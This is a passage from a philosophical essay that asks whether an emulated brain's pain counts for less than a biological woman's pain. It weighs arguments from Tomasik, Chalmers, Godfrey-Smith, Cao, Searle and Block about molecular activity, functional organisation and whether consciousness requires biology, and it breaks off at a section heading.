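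A theorist can avoid this by saying that identical computations share a single experience. But then any small difference between the two halves might bring the second experience back. The view also has an uncomfortable ethical implication. If three people were suffering in slightly different ways, it might seem worth nudging their brains into the same state to reduce the number of sufferers, even if one of them had to suffer more as a result.

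A multiplier based on physical bulk avoids both problems, because the two halves would share the original amount of experience and the button would not change the total. But it also implies that the owner of a water computer could double the computer's agony by fitting wider pipes, even though every gate would still give the same outputs.

It seems easier to accept that pressing the button adds moral weight than that widening the pipes does. The sheet lets the two halves respond separately to different inputs, whereas wider pipes give the computer no new ability. In a note added in 2012 to a forum post, *Sentience and brain size* (2009), Tomasik said he might accept that dividing a mind in two doubles its moral weight, since consciousness has no conservation law like the one for mass and energy.

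### Almond's case for redundancy

Paul Almond, who has written about minds and computation, thinks thickness does matter. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Almond says that a more redundant substrate seems to have more value, other things equal. He explains some of his reasoning in the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Suppose you know you are a program running on a computer, and you are about to open a box. A billion computers are running a version of you that will find a red ball, and one is running a version that will find a blue ball. Almond says you should expect red. He gives each version a *measure*, which is roughly how much it counts when you work out which situation you are in. A version with a thousandth of the measure would feel no different, but you should think it less likely that you are that version.

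Treating a billion identical programs as one program would make red and blue equally likely. Almond objects that the programs are never quite identical. One computer may use 11.964 volts for a certain digit and another 11.985, and calling these the same program means choosing to ignore the difference.

However, the billion computers are separate machines. Bostrom would also count a billion minds that are about to see red, and he can do so without giving any weight to thickness. Almond must also claim that the odds would stay the same if somebody joined the billion computers into one very redundant computer, and Bostrom's view gives us reason to deny that. Even if you were more likely to be the mind in the thicker computer, it wouldn't follow that its pain was worse.

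Redundancy would also describe only some of the processes in the woman's cells. When a neuron spikes, many sodium channels open together to carry one signal, so they are redundant in roughly Almond's sense. Gene transcription is not redundant in this sense, because copying a gene does not repeat any part of the signalling behind her pain.

### Lego, sorting and a nation of neurons

Tomasik's essay also contains several cases that count against giving weight to physical bulk. One compares a Lego computer with a microscopic one. He guesses that they matter about equally, since two robots controlled by them would behave identically. Someone might object that the Lego contains enough matter for millions of tiny computers. He replies that the Lego could be turned into those computers but isn't them now. A universe in which one small creature stubs its toe could be rearranged into a vast number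 of creatures stubbing their toes, but that doesn't make the one stubbed toe a catastrophe.

Inefficient algorithms raise a similar problem. Bubblesort and quicksort both sort a list into the same order, but on a thousand items in random order, bubblesort makes about 500,000 comparisons and quicksort about 11,000. If every step counted equally, sorting memories would add about 45 times as much moral weight to a mind that used bubblesort as to one that used quicksort. Tomasik doubts only that extra steps count in direct proportion, so they could still count a little.

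In *Sentience and brain size*, he had put the point more strongly. Programmers have written many functions that calculate factorials (the factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120), some short and fast, others long and slow. But a function either computes factorials or doesn't, however long its code is. If having an experience is like computing a factorial, the amount of processing behind it is irrelevant. He later said that he had been confused about consciousness when he wrote the post, though he still thought most of it sensible. His later view, that consciousness is a mixture of many abilities, weakens the comparison because a mixture can be present to a greater or lesser degree, but it doesn't give us a reason to give an experience more weight because it takes more steps to produce.

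The China brain is probably the hardest case for multiplying moral weight by the amount of physical processing. In this thought experiment, a billion people pass messages to one another according to rules, so that together they work like one brain. If the nation performs the same functions as a human brain, Tomasik is inclined to give it about the same weight as one human, allowing for how fast it runs. He finds it tempting to say that it matters a billion times as much as a person, but he rejects the idea because the people already count separately.

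Each "neuron" in this brain contains an entire human brain, so an enormous amount of activity takes place below the level of the signals. If such activity multiplied the weight of an experience, the nation's headache would be enormously worse than an ordinary one, partly because of whatever the citizens were thinking about while they passed messages. Few people would believe that. Tomasik warns that thought experiments like this one mostly trigger whatever intuitions their wording suggests, so it doesn't prove the multiplier wrong, but it tests the idea about as directly as we could ask.

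He also asks why someone who gives a human more weight than a mouse because it has more neurons should count neurons rather than atoms. If we counted atoms, a brain that had swollen with water after an injury would gain moral weight. His own argument about ion pumps has the same problem. Since he counts molecules inside neurons, he needs a reason not to count atoms as well. Without one, he would also have to count the atoms in a computer.

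A different example in the essay suggests that the strength of a pain depends on proportions. Harry, who is exercising to music, has 50 neurons signalling pain from his knee while 500 other signals register enjoyment, so he barely notices the pain. Sam, a snail, has 50 pain signals and only 5 pleasant ones, and he recoils at once. If strength depends on proportions, pumping doesn't change it, since pleasant signals need pumps as much as painful ones do.

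Carl Shulman objected that if all Harry's feelings became ten times weaker, he could still remember the earlier ones as stronger, which suggests that absolute strength matters too. But the woman and her emulation have the same memories and make the same comparisons, so this objection gives no reason to count their experiences differently.

### What one ATP molecule would have to count for

If molecular events add to a brain's moral weight, the amount they add depends on how much one of them counts compared with an event at a synapse. Small differences in that ratio can change the total enormously.

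Take a neuron that fires once a second and has 7,000 synapses, the average that Tomasik quotes for a human neuron. If every spike has an effect at every synapse, the neuron causes 7,000 synaptic events a second. In the same second it uses about 4.7 billion ATP molecules, according to the brain-imaging estimate. Let each synaptic event count for 1 and each ATP molecule for $r$. The molecular share of the total is then

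$$\frac{4.7 \times 10^9\, r}{7{,}000 + 4.7 \times 10^9\, r}$$

The two kinds of event contribute equally when $r = 7{,}000 / (4.7 \times 10^9)$, or about 1.5 millionths. If the woman's pain has a weight of 100, and we ignore the computer's own low-level activity, other rates give these results:

| Weight of one ATP molecule (one synaptic event = 1) | Molecular share | Weight of the emulation's pain |
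|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 0.00007% | Almost exactly 100 |
| One billionth | 0.07% | 99.93 |
| 1.5 millionths | 50% | 50 |
| One ten-thousandth | 98.5% | 1.5 |

Every rate in the table gives molecules the "nonzero" weight that Tomasik's premise requires. The premise makes no practical difference at the rate in the first row, but the emulation hardly matters at the rate in the last row.

It is hard to see what could determine the rate. Even the number of events depends on how we describe them. One cycle of the sodium-potassium pump could count as one event, four changes of state or the movement of five ions, so the total could change without anything changing in the brain. Part of a synaptic event would also be counted twice if the event counted for 1 and its molecules counted separately. The event consists of molecules moving and changing shape, and the neuron uses some of its ATP to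 restore the ions that the event lets through.

Energy would provide a common unit, but using it would give more weight to less efficient neurons. It might be better to weight each event by how much it affects the neuron's next signals. One missing synaptic event can sometimes decide whether another cell fires, while one missing ATP molecule out of 4.7 billion would almost never matter. This standard at least gives a reason for counting some events more than others. But a working emulation has to reproduce whatever effects pumping as a whole has on signals, so the activity the emulation leaves out would get no weight.

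Other moral judgements can limit the choice of rate even if, as Tomasik could say, it is a moral choice that nothing in biology could settle. Suppose a fever raised the woman's ATP use by 10% without changing how the burn felt. At a rate of one ten-thousandth, the fever would make her pain count for nearly 10% more, while at one billionth it would add less than a hundredth of a percent. Anyone who thinks a fever shouldn't make the same pain matter noticeably more has to choose a rate far below a ten-thousandth. This gives a rough upper limit, but no reason to choose a rate above zero.

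### Lessons from counting neurons

Researchers who compare animals have debated a similar proposal, that an animal's moral weight is proportional to its number of neurons. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million, so a unit of human welfare would count for about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, by Adam Shriver, considers three reasons for weighting animals this way.

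One reason is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent. Shriver replies that the link is loose, since a brain's processing capacity also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a cell can fire again. He also doubts that intelligence adds moral weight, and notes that it sometimes makes pain easier to bear, as when people tell themselves it will soon be over. In any case, the woman and her emulation are equally intelligent, so intelligence gives no reason to weigh their experiences differently.

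Extra neurons might also add moral weight by producing more consciousness, or stronger pleasure and pain. Shriver finds little support for this in brain imaging. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker area of cortex, but others link more pain with less brain volume in areas associated with pain. Researchers have looked for a reliable sign of pain in brain scans in hundreds of experiments, and the patterns of activity and their connections to behaviour seem to matter more than the number of active neurons.

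This evidence also counts against the idea that pumping more ions makes a pain feel stronger. It is weaker evidence against a multiplier, because experimenters measure how much pain people report or show, and a multiplier could add moral weight without changing either. But if no experiment could provide evidence against a multiplier, none could support it.

The remaining reason is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons for abilities that matter to its welfare. Feeling pain, for example, probably requires some way to represent the body and to register how strong the pain is. Shriver agrees that there are minimums, but he points out that bees, which have very few neurons, can play and can recognise by touch an object they have only seen. If the abilities are what matter, testing for them makes more sense than counting neurons. The woman's brain needs working pumps for such abilities,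 but her emulation has the same abilities without pumps, so counting pumps would be misleading for the emulation.

Shriver, writing for Rethink Priorities, would still include neuron counts as one factor among several, because they probably give some indication of how much information a brain can process. That reason doesn't apply to pumping that has no effect on signals, because such pumping doesn't help the brain process more information.

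### The best case for a multiplier

A more careful defender could drop the idea that weight rises in proportion to activity but still make some allowance for complexity, which seems reasonable. Many computer chips contain a branch predictor, a small circuit that guesses which instructions the chip will need next. If we treat it as an agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Yet nobody would give that failure the same weight as a zebra's agony while a predator tears it apart. Tomasik prefers to let weight rise gradually with complexity, since a fixed minimum would treat almost identical minds on either side of it very differently.

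He suggests, as a rough approximation, weighting a brain with $n$ neurons by $n^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he intuitively feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much, which gives an $\alpha$ of 2/5. This function is *concave*, meaning each additional neuron adds less weight than the one before. This fits the fact that large brains often contain many neurons doing similar jobs.

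Someone who thinks pumps count could apply the same formula to the total of synaptic and molecular events. If an ATP molecule counts for one ten-thousandth of a synaptic event, the brain's total is about 68 times the emulation's. With $\alpha = 2/5$, the woman's pain would then count for about 5.4 times as much as the emulation's, instead of 68 times. If the rate were set so that molecules and synapses contributed equally to the total, her pain would count for about 1.3 times as much, instead of twice. Concave weighting therefore makes the choice of rate matter less, but a defender of this view still has to choose one.

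It also gives an intermediate answer about Bostrom's wires. If weight depends on thickness this way, splitting the computer in two gives a total of $2 \times (1/2)^{2/5}$, or about 1.5 times the original. The insulation would add about half a mind's worth of moral weight, compared with none on the thick-wire inference and a whole mind's worth on Bostrom's view. This might be an acceptable compromise, but a lone computer with thick wires would still count for more than one with thin wires.

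The weight might also level off as processing increases. Tomasik quotes someone who favours a concave function of the number of synapses and wouldn't be surprised if it flattened out well before the level of fish, or even insects. If the weight added by low-level activity levelled off in the same way, the woman and a detailed emulation could both be past that point, and their pains would then count equally.

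A defender could also limit the multiplier to activity relevant to the pain. Tomasik, writing about bees, similarly suggests comparing only the parts of each brain that "run the relevant pieces of pain code". The woman's pumps would then count in the neurons that respond to the burn, but not in those that recognise faces. Her pain would get no extra weight from unrelated activity, and the citizens' private thoughts would not make the nation's headache worse.

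But a defender of the multiplier has to explain which activity counts. If activity counts only when it affects the signals behind the pain, the emulation already reproduces that effect. If activity counts whenever pain increases it, the pumps in those neurons qualify, but so does a racing heart. Tomasik compares minds with paintings and suggests that someone who values art for its own sake might value a large, detailed painting more than a small, simple one. That seems reasonable, but the detail has to be in the picture, since a thicker canvas adds fibres without making the painting better. The defender still needs to show that the pumping left out of the emulation is more like detail in the picture than fibres in the canvas.

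## Whether a mind's functions include what happens inside its cells

If pumping were part of what the woman's mind does, she and her emulation would differ in function as well as material, and a functionalist could say that they have different minds. The best-known reason to doubt this is David Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. Whether it works depends on how finely we have to describe what a neuron does.

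### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends *organizational invariance*, the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, their possible states, and how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs. It leaves out what the components are made of.

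A brain has many functional organisations, because we could treat each hemisphere, neuron or molecule as a component. Chalmers chooses a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He thinks neurons are probably fine enough, and that glia would be components too if they turned out to matter. He also grants that we can imagine a silicon copy of a brain that feels nothing, but he claims that the laws of nature don't permit one.

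Suppose they do permit one. The woman's pain is a seven, and a silicon system with the same organisation feels nothing. Engineers turn her brain into that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that takes in the same signals and sends out the same ones. Her organisation never changes, so she goes on saying "seven". But at the end there is no pain, so it must have gone in one of two ways:

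1. *It vanished all at once.* Replacing some single neuron removed it, so the engineers could turn her pain on and off by swapping that cell back and forth. At a finer scale, a few molecules would be enough. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law has a jump like this.
2. *It faded.* Halfway through, she says "seven" and judges it to be a seven, but feels only a twinge. Her reasoning is in perfect order, yet she is badly wrong about her own pain.

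Chalmers calls the second possibility *fading qualia*, qualia being the felt qualities of experience. People are sometimes wrong about their own experience, as when a blind patient insists that he can see, but those patients' reasoning is impaired and hers isn't. John Searle suggested that she might know the truth but be unable to say it, listening in horror as her voice reports a pain she no longer has. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could produce this horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. He concludes that her pain would not fade, and that the silicon system therefore feels pain.

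This bears on moral weight as well as moral status, because a pain rated seven loses intensity when it fades to a twinge. But if silicon dimmed every feeling by the same proportion and then dimmed them no further, the woman's "seven" might still be correct on her own scale, since the pain would still hurt more than her sixes and less than her eights. Chalmers admits a similar gap for colours. Someone who sees blue where others see red still experiences every distinction they claim to, so the fading argument doesn't rule out such cases, and he has a second argument for them.

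### Flipping a switch

Suitable versions of the woman's brain form a series, from 0% silicon to 10% and so on up to 100%. If her pain is very different at the two ends, it must differ noticeably between at least one pair of neighbouring brains. The engineers take the chips that only the second brain in such a pair has and install them in the first, next to the neurons they duplicate. A switch determines whether the neurons or the chips are connected to the rest of her brain.

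If her pain is a seven with the neurons and a five with the chips, it jumps up and down as the engineers flip the switch. But her functional organisation is the same in both positions, so she doesn't remark on the change or even pause. Chalmers calls this *dancing qualia*. He finds it extremely implausible that someone who is thinking clearly and paying attention to her pain could miss such a change. (He keeps the replaced part small because a switch that replaced half her brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier pain to compare.)

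Chalmers also points out that molecules in a living brain move around constantly while the neurons go on doing the same jobs, which applies directly to Tomasik's examples. If experience depended on these details, our experiences might be changing drastically all the time without our noticing. We normally dismiss this possibility because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts that dancing qualia are possible has given up that assumption. Chalmers concludes that biochemistry matters to experience only through its effect on functional organisation.

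The argument has a gap that helps Tomasik more than it helps someone who thinks silicon feels nothing. Suppose the woman's pain falls from 7 to 6.5 over ten steps. Each step lowers it by only 0.05, which she might well fail to notice, so her silence would not show that her pain was unchanged. Chalmers accepts that slight differences like this could escape his argument, though he thinks it would be odd if only small ones were possible. He also points out that an experience may depend mostly on a small region of the brain, which the engineers could replace all at once. That would leave only differences too small to notice even in a direct comparison. Tomasik's premise about low-level activity requires only a small loss of moral weight, but a loss that small would hardly matter in practice.

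### The objection that nothing is a perfect duplicate

Both arguments assume that a chip can do what a neuron does. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replies that functional sameness is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or two processes that used to be simultaneous might happen at slightly different times. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how closely the timing must match for the copy to be "perfect".

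Timing is part of what a brain does, though philosophers tend to ignore it, just as we say the same word processor runs on a fast computer and a slow one. Godfrey-Smith argues that as chips replace neurons, small differences build up inside the system and then in its behaviour. Chalmers meant to hold function constant and ask whether experience could change. Experience may change, "First a little, then a lot," if function changes too.

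Godfrey-Smith credits much of this thinking to Rosa Cao, who argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that evolution has thoroughly entangled the brain's metabolic and informational processes. ATP, for example, is fuel inside a cell, but brain cells also use it to signal to one another. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* gives the example of nitric oxide, a small molecule that affects how synapses change and that passes between neurons, glia and blood vessels. Cao also counts changes inside a neuron among its outputs, because they alter how it responds later. A chip that matched a neuron's current spikes but didn't change as the neuron does would fail to match its later spikes.

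Cao concludes that few materials other than living cells, and perhaps none, could do all these jobs at once. She points out that this is compatible with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, which says only that systems with the same organisation have the same experience. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case, the woman could not be faithfully emulated, and there would be no emulated pain to weigh against hers.

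Chirimuuta makes a related claim about energy use in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). She calls a system *practically medium independent* if engineers, working from a formal description rich enough to explain its behaviour, could feasibly build it in a very different material. She argues that brains don't meet this definition because evolution saved energy by exploiting the particular properties of cells, and other materials can't do the same work without using drastically more energy. This could be a good reason to expect that nobody will emulate a brain. But if someone did build a working emulation, its high energy use wouldn't make its pain any less important.

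The objection does show that Chalmers can't establish that the woman and her emulation feel *exactly* the same. But that standard is very demanding, since her own neurons don't behave in exactly the same way from one minute to the next, and nobody thinks this leaves her pain in doubt. Godfrey-Smith says that if a process behind an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience differs by about that much. Such differences would have to become large for a pain to fade to a twinge. He also concedes that the objection doesn't rule out a computer reproducing everything that matters much.

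### Staying within the noise

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers considers the objection that brain processes are continuous while computers work in discrete steps, so rounding errors might grow until the copy behaves differently. He replies that no process in a brain can depend on more precision than its random noise permits, so a copy doesn't need more precision either. For reproducing someone's mental abilities, he says, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulations relies on the same point about noise.

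It isn't quite enough for each chip to stay within the noise of the neuron it replaces. Suppose a neuron's response time varies randomly, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a chip is late by a fixed amount $b$. Along a chain of $n$ cells, and assuming that each cell's noise is independent of the others', the random variation and the delay grow at different rates:

$$\text{noise} = \sigma\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{delay} = nb$$

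If the natural variation $\sigma$ is 1 millisecond and the chip's average delay $b$ is 0.4 milliseconds, no one could tell from a single response that a chip had replaced the neuron. But after a hundred cells, the natural variation is 10 milliseconds and the delay is 40. The delay exceeds the variation once the number of cells $n$ is greater than $(\sigma/b)^2$, which here takes only seven cells. So Godfrey-Smith is right that small differences can accumulate. The engineers could fix this difference by correcting the chips' average timing and adding random variation of the same size as the neurons', and Chalmers does suggest simulating the noise as well.

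Godfrey-Smith replies that a neuron also changes through use. He cites recordings from sea slugs and cultured cortical neurons in which the response to a repeated stimulus varied with the cells' earlier activity. The rules governing a neuron's responses keep changing, and each change affects later ones, whereas engineers design computers not to change through ordinary use. Comparing a single operation of the neuron with a single operation of the chip therefore misses most of the difference.

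Godfrey-Smith makes a large exception for changes that somebody programs in. The fly neuron model in which sodium builds up and drives the pump is only a few equations, yet it also changes with use. His reply therefore works well against a chip that always follows the same rule, but much less well against one whose rules change as the neuron's do. It is unclear whether researchers could find all those rules, but Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's functions then matter.

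The length of the experience also matters. Cao says that plasticity, a brain's capacity to change with experience, may be safe to ignore over a few hundred milliseconds, although some self-modification could matter even then. Differences between the emulation and the woman's brain have little time to accumulate during a half-second pain. Over a year, they might make the emulation a noticeably different person from the woman, but two people who started out the same and led different lives would also become different, and neither would feel less pain as a result.

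### The molecular storm

Godfrey-Smith also says which fine details he thinks matter. In his paper on metabolism, he describes conditions at the nanometre scale, where cells do their chemistry. This happens in water, whose molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with much more force than any protein can exert. He borrows the phrase "molecular storm" for this random motion, which a cell nudges in useful directions to get things done.

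A living cell uses this chemistry to maintain itself, and it seeks some conditions and avoids others. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving and tumbles in a random direction if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith sees a minimal kind of subject here, but he thinks feeling also requires richer sensing and action, which in animals developed with nervous systems.

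His view is a fine-grained functionalism. He thinks a computer can really learn and perceive, in a broad sense of those words, and that its materials lack no special ingredient. But a brain's information processing is bound up with its metabolism, so a computer shares only the brain's coarse functions. He concludes only that we have no reason to think a computer of the usual kind could have experience relevantly similar to ours.

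If this is right, the pumps and genes are part of how a cell keeps itself alive, and that activity also shapes how the cell handles signals. But some non-living things also have the features that Godfrey-Smith emphasises. Brunet and Halina (2020), in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, sort his criteria into scale, context and randomness, and argue that some existing molecular machines meet all three. One example is the Brownian computer, which uses the random motion of molecules to carry out its steps. They conclude that artificial intelligence built on such machines would be a candidate for sentience.

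Godfrey-Smith could accept much of this, because he allows that an artificial system might have the right functions. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the molecular storm to explain why the woman's pain counts for more than her emulation's. Engineers could run her emulation on a Brownian computer, where the storm underlies every calculation, and it is hard to believe that this would change how much its pain matters. A defender would have to say that the storm counts only if it also sustains a living cell or takes part in the mind's processing in some particular way.

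Godfrey-Smith wanted to make sense of how life arises from physical processes, simple cognition from life, and experience from cognition in a metabolising creature. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that he achieves none of this, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. Modularity would also help the emulation's defenders, since engineers can often leave out a module if they know what it contributes to the others.

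### Brain rhythms

In his later work, Godfrey-Smith conjectures more specifically that felt experience depends on the combination of the spikes neurons send to one another and slow electrical oscillations. These oscillations can spread across large parts of the brain, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them. Ions moving back and forth across cell membranes produce them, and many of these movements are too weak to set off a spike. Spikes and oscillations influence each other, but Godfrey-Smith thinks they are partly distinct.

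He finds the proposal attractive partly because of what experience is like. At any moment a person may be attending to one thing while their mood, their energy, background noise and the feel of their body all affect the whole experience. A brain-wide pattern that many influences modify at once seems well suited to explaining this.

The rhythms change between sleep and waking, under anaesthesia, and with attention. But they could be a byproduct, as many neuroscientists think, and even pendulum clocks can fall into step with each other. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, takes this objection seriously and uses research on fruit flies to answer it.

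In a 2003 experiment, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape across a fly's field of view and recorded two electrical responses in its brain, one at 20 to 30 cycles per second and one slower. According to Godfrey-Smith, the two responses behaved quite differently.

| | 20–30 cycles per second | Slower wave |
|---|---|---|
| Changed with reward | Yes | No |
| Sensitive to the object's shape | Yes | No |
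| Sensitive to the lighting of object and background | No | Yes |
| In a sleep-like state | Much weaker | Not much weaker |

Only the faster rhythm seemed to follow the fly's attention to objects. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues tested this further in 2020 by showing flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, that object's flicker rate shows up in the fly's brain activity. Flies usually prefer large objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains, to make them associate the small object with reward. The flies then became more likely to attend to the small object, and its flicker and the faster rhythm became synchronised.

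These results make it less likely that the rhythm is a uniform background to all brain activity. But the rhythm could follow the fly's attention closely without affecting it. The researchers changed what interested the fly and watched the rhythm change. Changing the rhythm and seeing the fly's attention change would have been better evidence, as Godfrey-Smith says himself. He mentions human studies in which a device on the scalp brought one slow rhythm into closer synchrony and people did better on memory tasks. That suggests the rhythm has some effect, though perhaps more on memory than on feeling. Ned Block has pointed out to him that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker that might disturb their brain rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much to consciousness, Block asks, why doesn't the flicker have obvious effects on experience? Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and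 doesn't claim to have an answer.

Even if he is right, the rhythms support only part of Tomasik's list. They depend on ions crossing membranes, which connects them to the pumps that maintain the ion supply, but gene transcription has no special role in them. They also span many cells, so an emulation could represent them without simulating molecules. Even the simple integrate-and-fire unit has a voltage that varies while it stays below the firing threshold.

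Godfrey-Smith answers that calculating a rhythm isn't the same as having one. On his view, a machine with real rhythms would need hardware in which the size and shape of the parts affected the oscillations, with something like a cell membrane at each node of the network. Chalmers accepts that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, but he thinks a simulation has the real thing whenever that thing depends only on organisation. A simulation of a causal loop, for example, contains a causal loop. They disagree about whether a rhythm's contribution to experience depends only on organisation, as a causal loop does, or also on physical properties, as a hurricane's wetness does. The fly experiments can't settle this, because both sides can accept that rhythms affect attention.

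### From a different pain to a lesser one

If Godfrey-Smith is right that the woman's mind includes fine-grained activity that her emulation lacks, their experiences may differ. But the difference is symmetric, so if difference alone lowered moral weight, the emulation could discount her for the same reason.

The difference might not affect how bad the pain is. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes being in pain from being in a particular kind of pain, and fine-grained activity could easily affect only the kind. A burn and a toothache feel different, but if the woman rates both a seven and is equally desperate for each to stop, that difference gives a doctor no reason to treat one before the other. The emulation's pain might differ from hers in a similar way, perhaps with a quality no human has ever felt.

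If the difference does affect how bad the pain is, it could make the emulation's pain worse. In mouse spinal cords and swimming tadpoles, pumps inhibit neurons after intense activity. If they do the same in some of the neurons behind the woman's pain, an emulation that left out this effect might have pain that lasted longer or hurt more, in which case it would deserve more weight than she does. A good emulation would include the effect, but the example shows that removing a biological process can increase suffering.

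To conclude that the emulation's pain counts for less, we need something like the premise that the fine-grained activity in the woman's brain makes her pain worse for her than it would otherwise be, and that nothing in the emulation makes its pain worse to the same degree. Neither Cao nor Godfrey-Smith argues for this. Cao asks whether other materials can perform the brain's functions, and Godfrey-Smith's ethical conclusion is that we have more reason for caution about many animals than about present-day computers.

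His idea that sentience comes in degrees might help supply the premise. He thinks there is probably no sharp line between beings that feel and beings that don't, and he asks what that would mean for moral consideration but doesn't answer. One could answer that moral weight falls with the degree of sentience. If that degree also depended on brain rhythms, an emulation that lacked them would count for less. But the fly experiments don't support the claim that the degree of sentience depends on rhythms, because they link a rhythm to which object the fly attends to, not to how much the fly feels.

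Tomasik would get the direction from his premise that more complex functional behaviour brings more weight. On that premise, missing functions do reduce the emulation's weight, provided that it has no extra functions to make up for them. It might have some, such as circuits that detect and correct errors in its memory. If the fine-grained functions of cells count towards the woman's total, a defender has to explain why these wouldn't count towards the emulation's. The defender could reasonably say that error correction has nothing to do with the emulation's pain, but would then have to show that copying a gene has something to do with the woman's.

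## Whether consciousness needs biological machinery

A stronger claim than Tomasik's is that nothing can feel pain without certain biological processes. If that is true, and the woman's emulation leaves those processes out, the emulation has no pain at all, rather than pain that counts for 99% or 50% as much as hers. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* uses the term "biological requirement" for the general idea that having experiences requires having biological states. The emulation might still matter on Kant's view, but not because of anything it feels.

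Showing that pain requires a process also wouldn't show that more of that process adds moral weight. If pain requires ion pumps, a brain with twice as many pumps need not have pain that counts for more, and the woman's pumps give her no advantage over a mouse, whose neurons have them too. The required process might be very simple. So even a good argument that experience needs biology would not support Tomasik's premise that more complex activity brings more weight.

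### Storms, stomachs and ice

In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his BBC Reith lectures, Searle (1984) held that the behaviour of the brain's elements causes mental processes, and that the structure those elements form realises them. He saw consciousness as a biological process, much like digestion. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a survey of theories of consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can simulate the chemical reactions in a stomach, but breaking down food takes real acids and enzymes. Searle made the same point about weather in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench us, he argued, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to produce real pain.

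Functionalists reply that a simulated storm does drench the things simulated in it. On his podcast, Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll suggested to the philosopher Ned Block that a person in an accurately simulated storm would say they were getting wet. Likewise, if the emulated woman's burn hurts anyone, it hurts her rather than the engineers.

The reply shows that the engineers staying dry is no evidence against emulated pain. It doesn't show that the pain is real, because Searle can answer that no water touches the simulated person either. The program only records that person as wet, and it might likewise record the woman as being in pain when she feels nothing.

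Block gave Carroll a more careful version of the argument, about carrying out a computation rather than simulating something. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine can carry out the computations that describe freezing without any liquid turning solid. Block thinks we don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or more like freezing. If he is right, the storm example illustrates how a computation might fail to produce consciousness, but it doesn't make that any more likely.

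Searle argued separately that running a program is never enough for a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rules. The man answers perfectly but understands neither the questions nor his answers. Many functionalists reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which the man is only a part. Even if Searle is right, we can't learn from his argument what a brain has that the room lacks. He allowed that a different chemistry might also produce a mind, and he considered this a question for experiment.

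### Roles, realisers and comb jellies

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block tries to say what the missing ingredient might be. He relies on the distinction between a functional role and its realiser. A machine made of relays and switches can add the same two numbers as one made of gears and pulleys, but the two differ in what Block calls their *subcomputational* mechanisms, which lie below the level at which we describe the calculation.

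Every human brain has both the functional roles and the biological machinery that fills them, so studying humans can't show which of the two consciousness depends on. People who think it depends on the roles will tend to attribute consciousness to sophisticated computers, while those who think it depends on the machinery will tend to attribute it to simple animals whose nerves work like ours. Block said on the Mindscape podcast that he has no reason to favour either view and would give each a 50% chance.

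He doesn't think the material itself matters. Neurons use sodium, potassium and calcium, but he supposes other ions might do as well if the mechanism were similar. The mechanism he suggests is the alternation of electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them.

His evidence comes from comb jellies, transparent sea animals that may have been the first to branch off from all other animals. During at least one stage of their lives, their nervous system is entirely electrical except where it connects to sense organs and muscles. The other branch, which led to insects, octopuses and people, developed nervous systems that mix electrical and chemical signals, so perhaps consciousness needs that mixture.

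Block calls this "just a speculation", and he mentions newer findings that may count against part of the evolutionary story. He is also comparing two branches that differ in many ways. And if chemical signalling helped complex animals evolve, it probably did so by letting their nervous systems do something useful. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on his article, Block considers two such benefits. One is that chemical synapses let one neuron inhibit another, though he admits that some electrical synapses do this too. The other is learning, which in animals depends on chemical synapses. These benefits would explain why evolution favoured the chemical step, but a working emulation also inhibits and learns, and they give no reason to think that a system which does so by other means feels nothing.

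The blog post also points out that any realiser has a role of its own at a finer scale. A neurotransmitter molecule, for example, realises a signal but also has its own causes and effects. The dispute may therefore be about how finely we should describe functions, as it was for Godfrey-Smith. Block replies that at finer and finer scales we must eventually reach something that isn't computational. He may be right, but that doesn't tell us whether consciousness depends on anything at that scale.

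### Keeping a body alive

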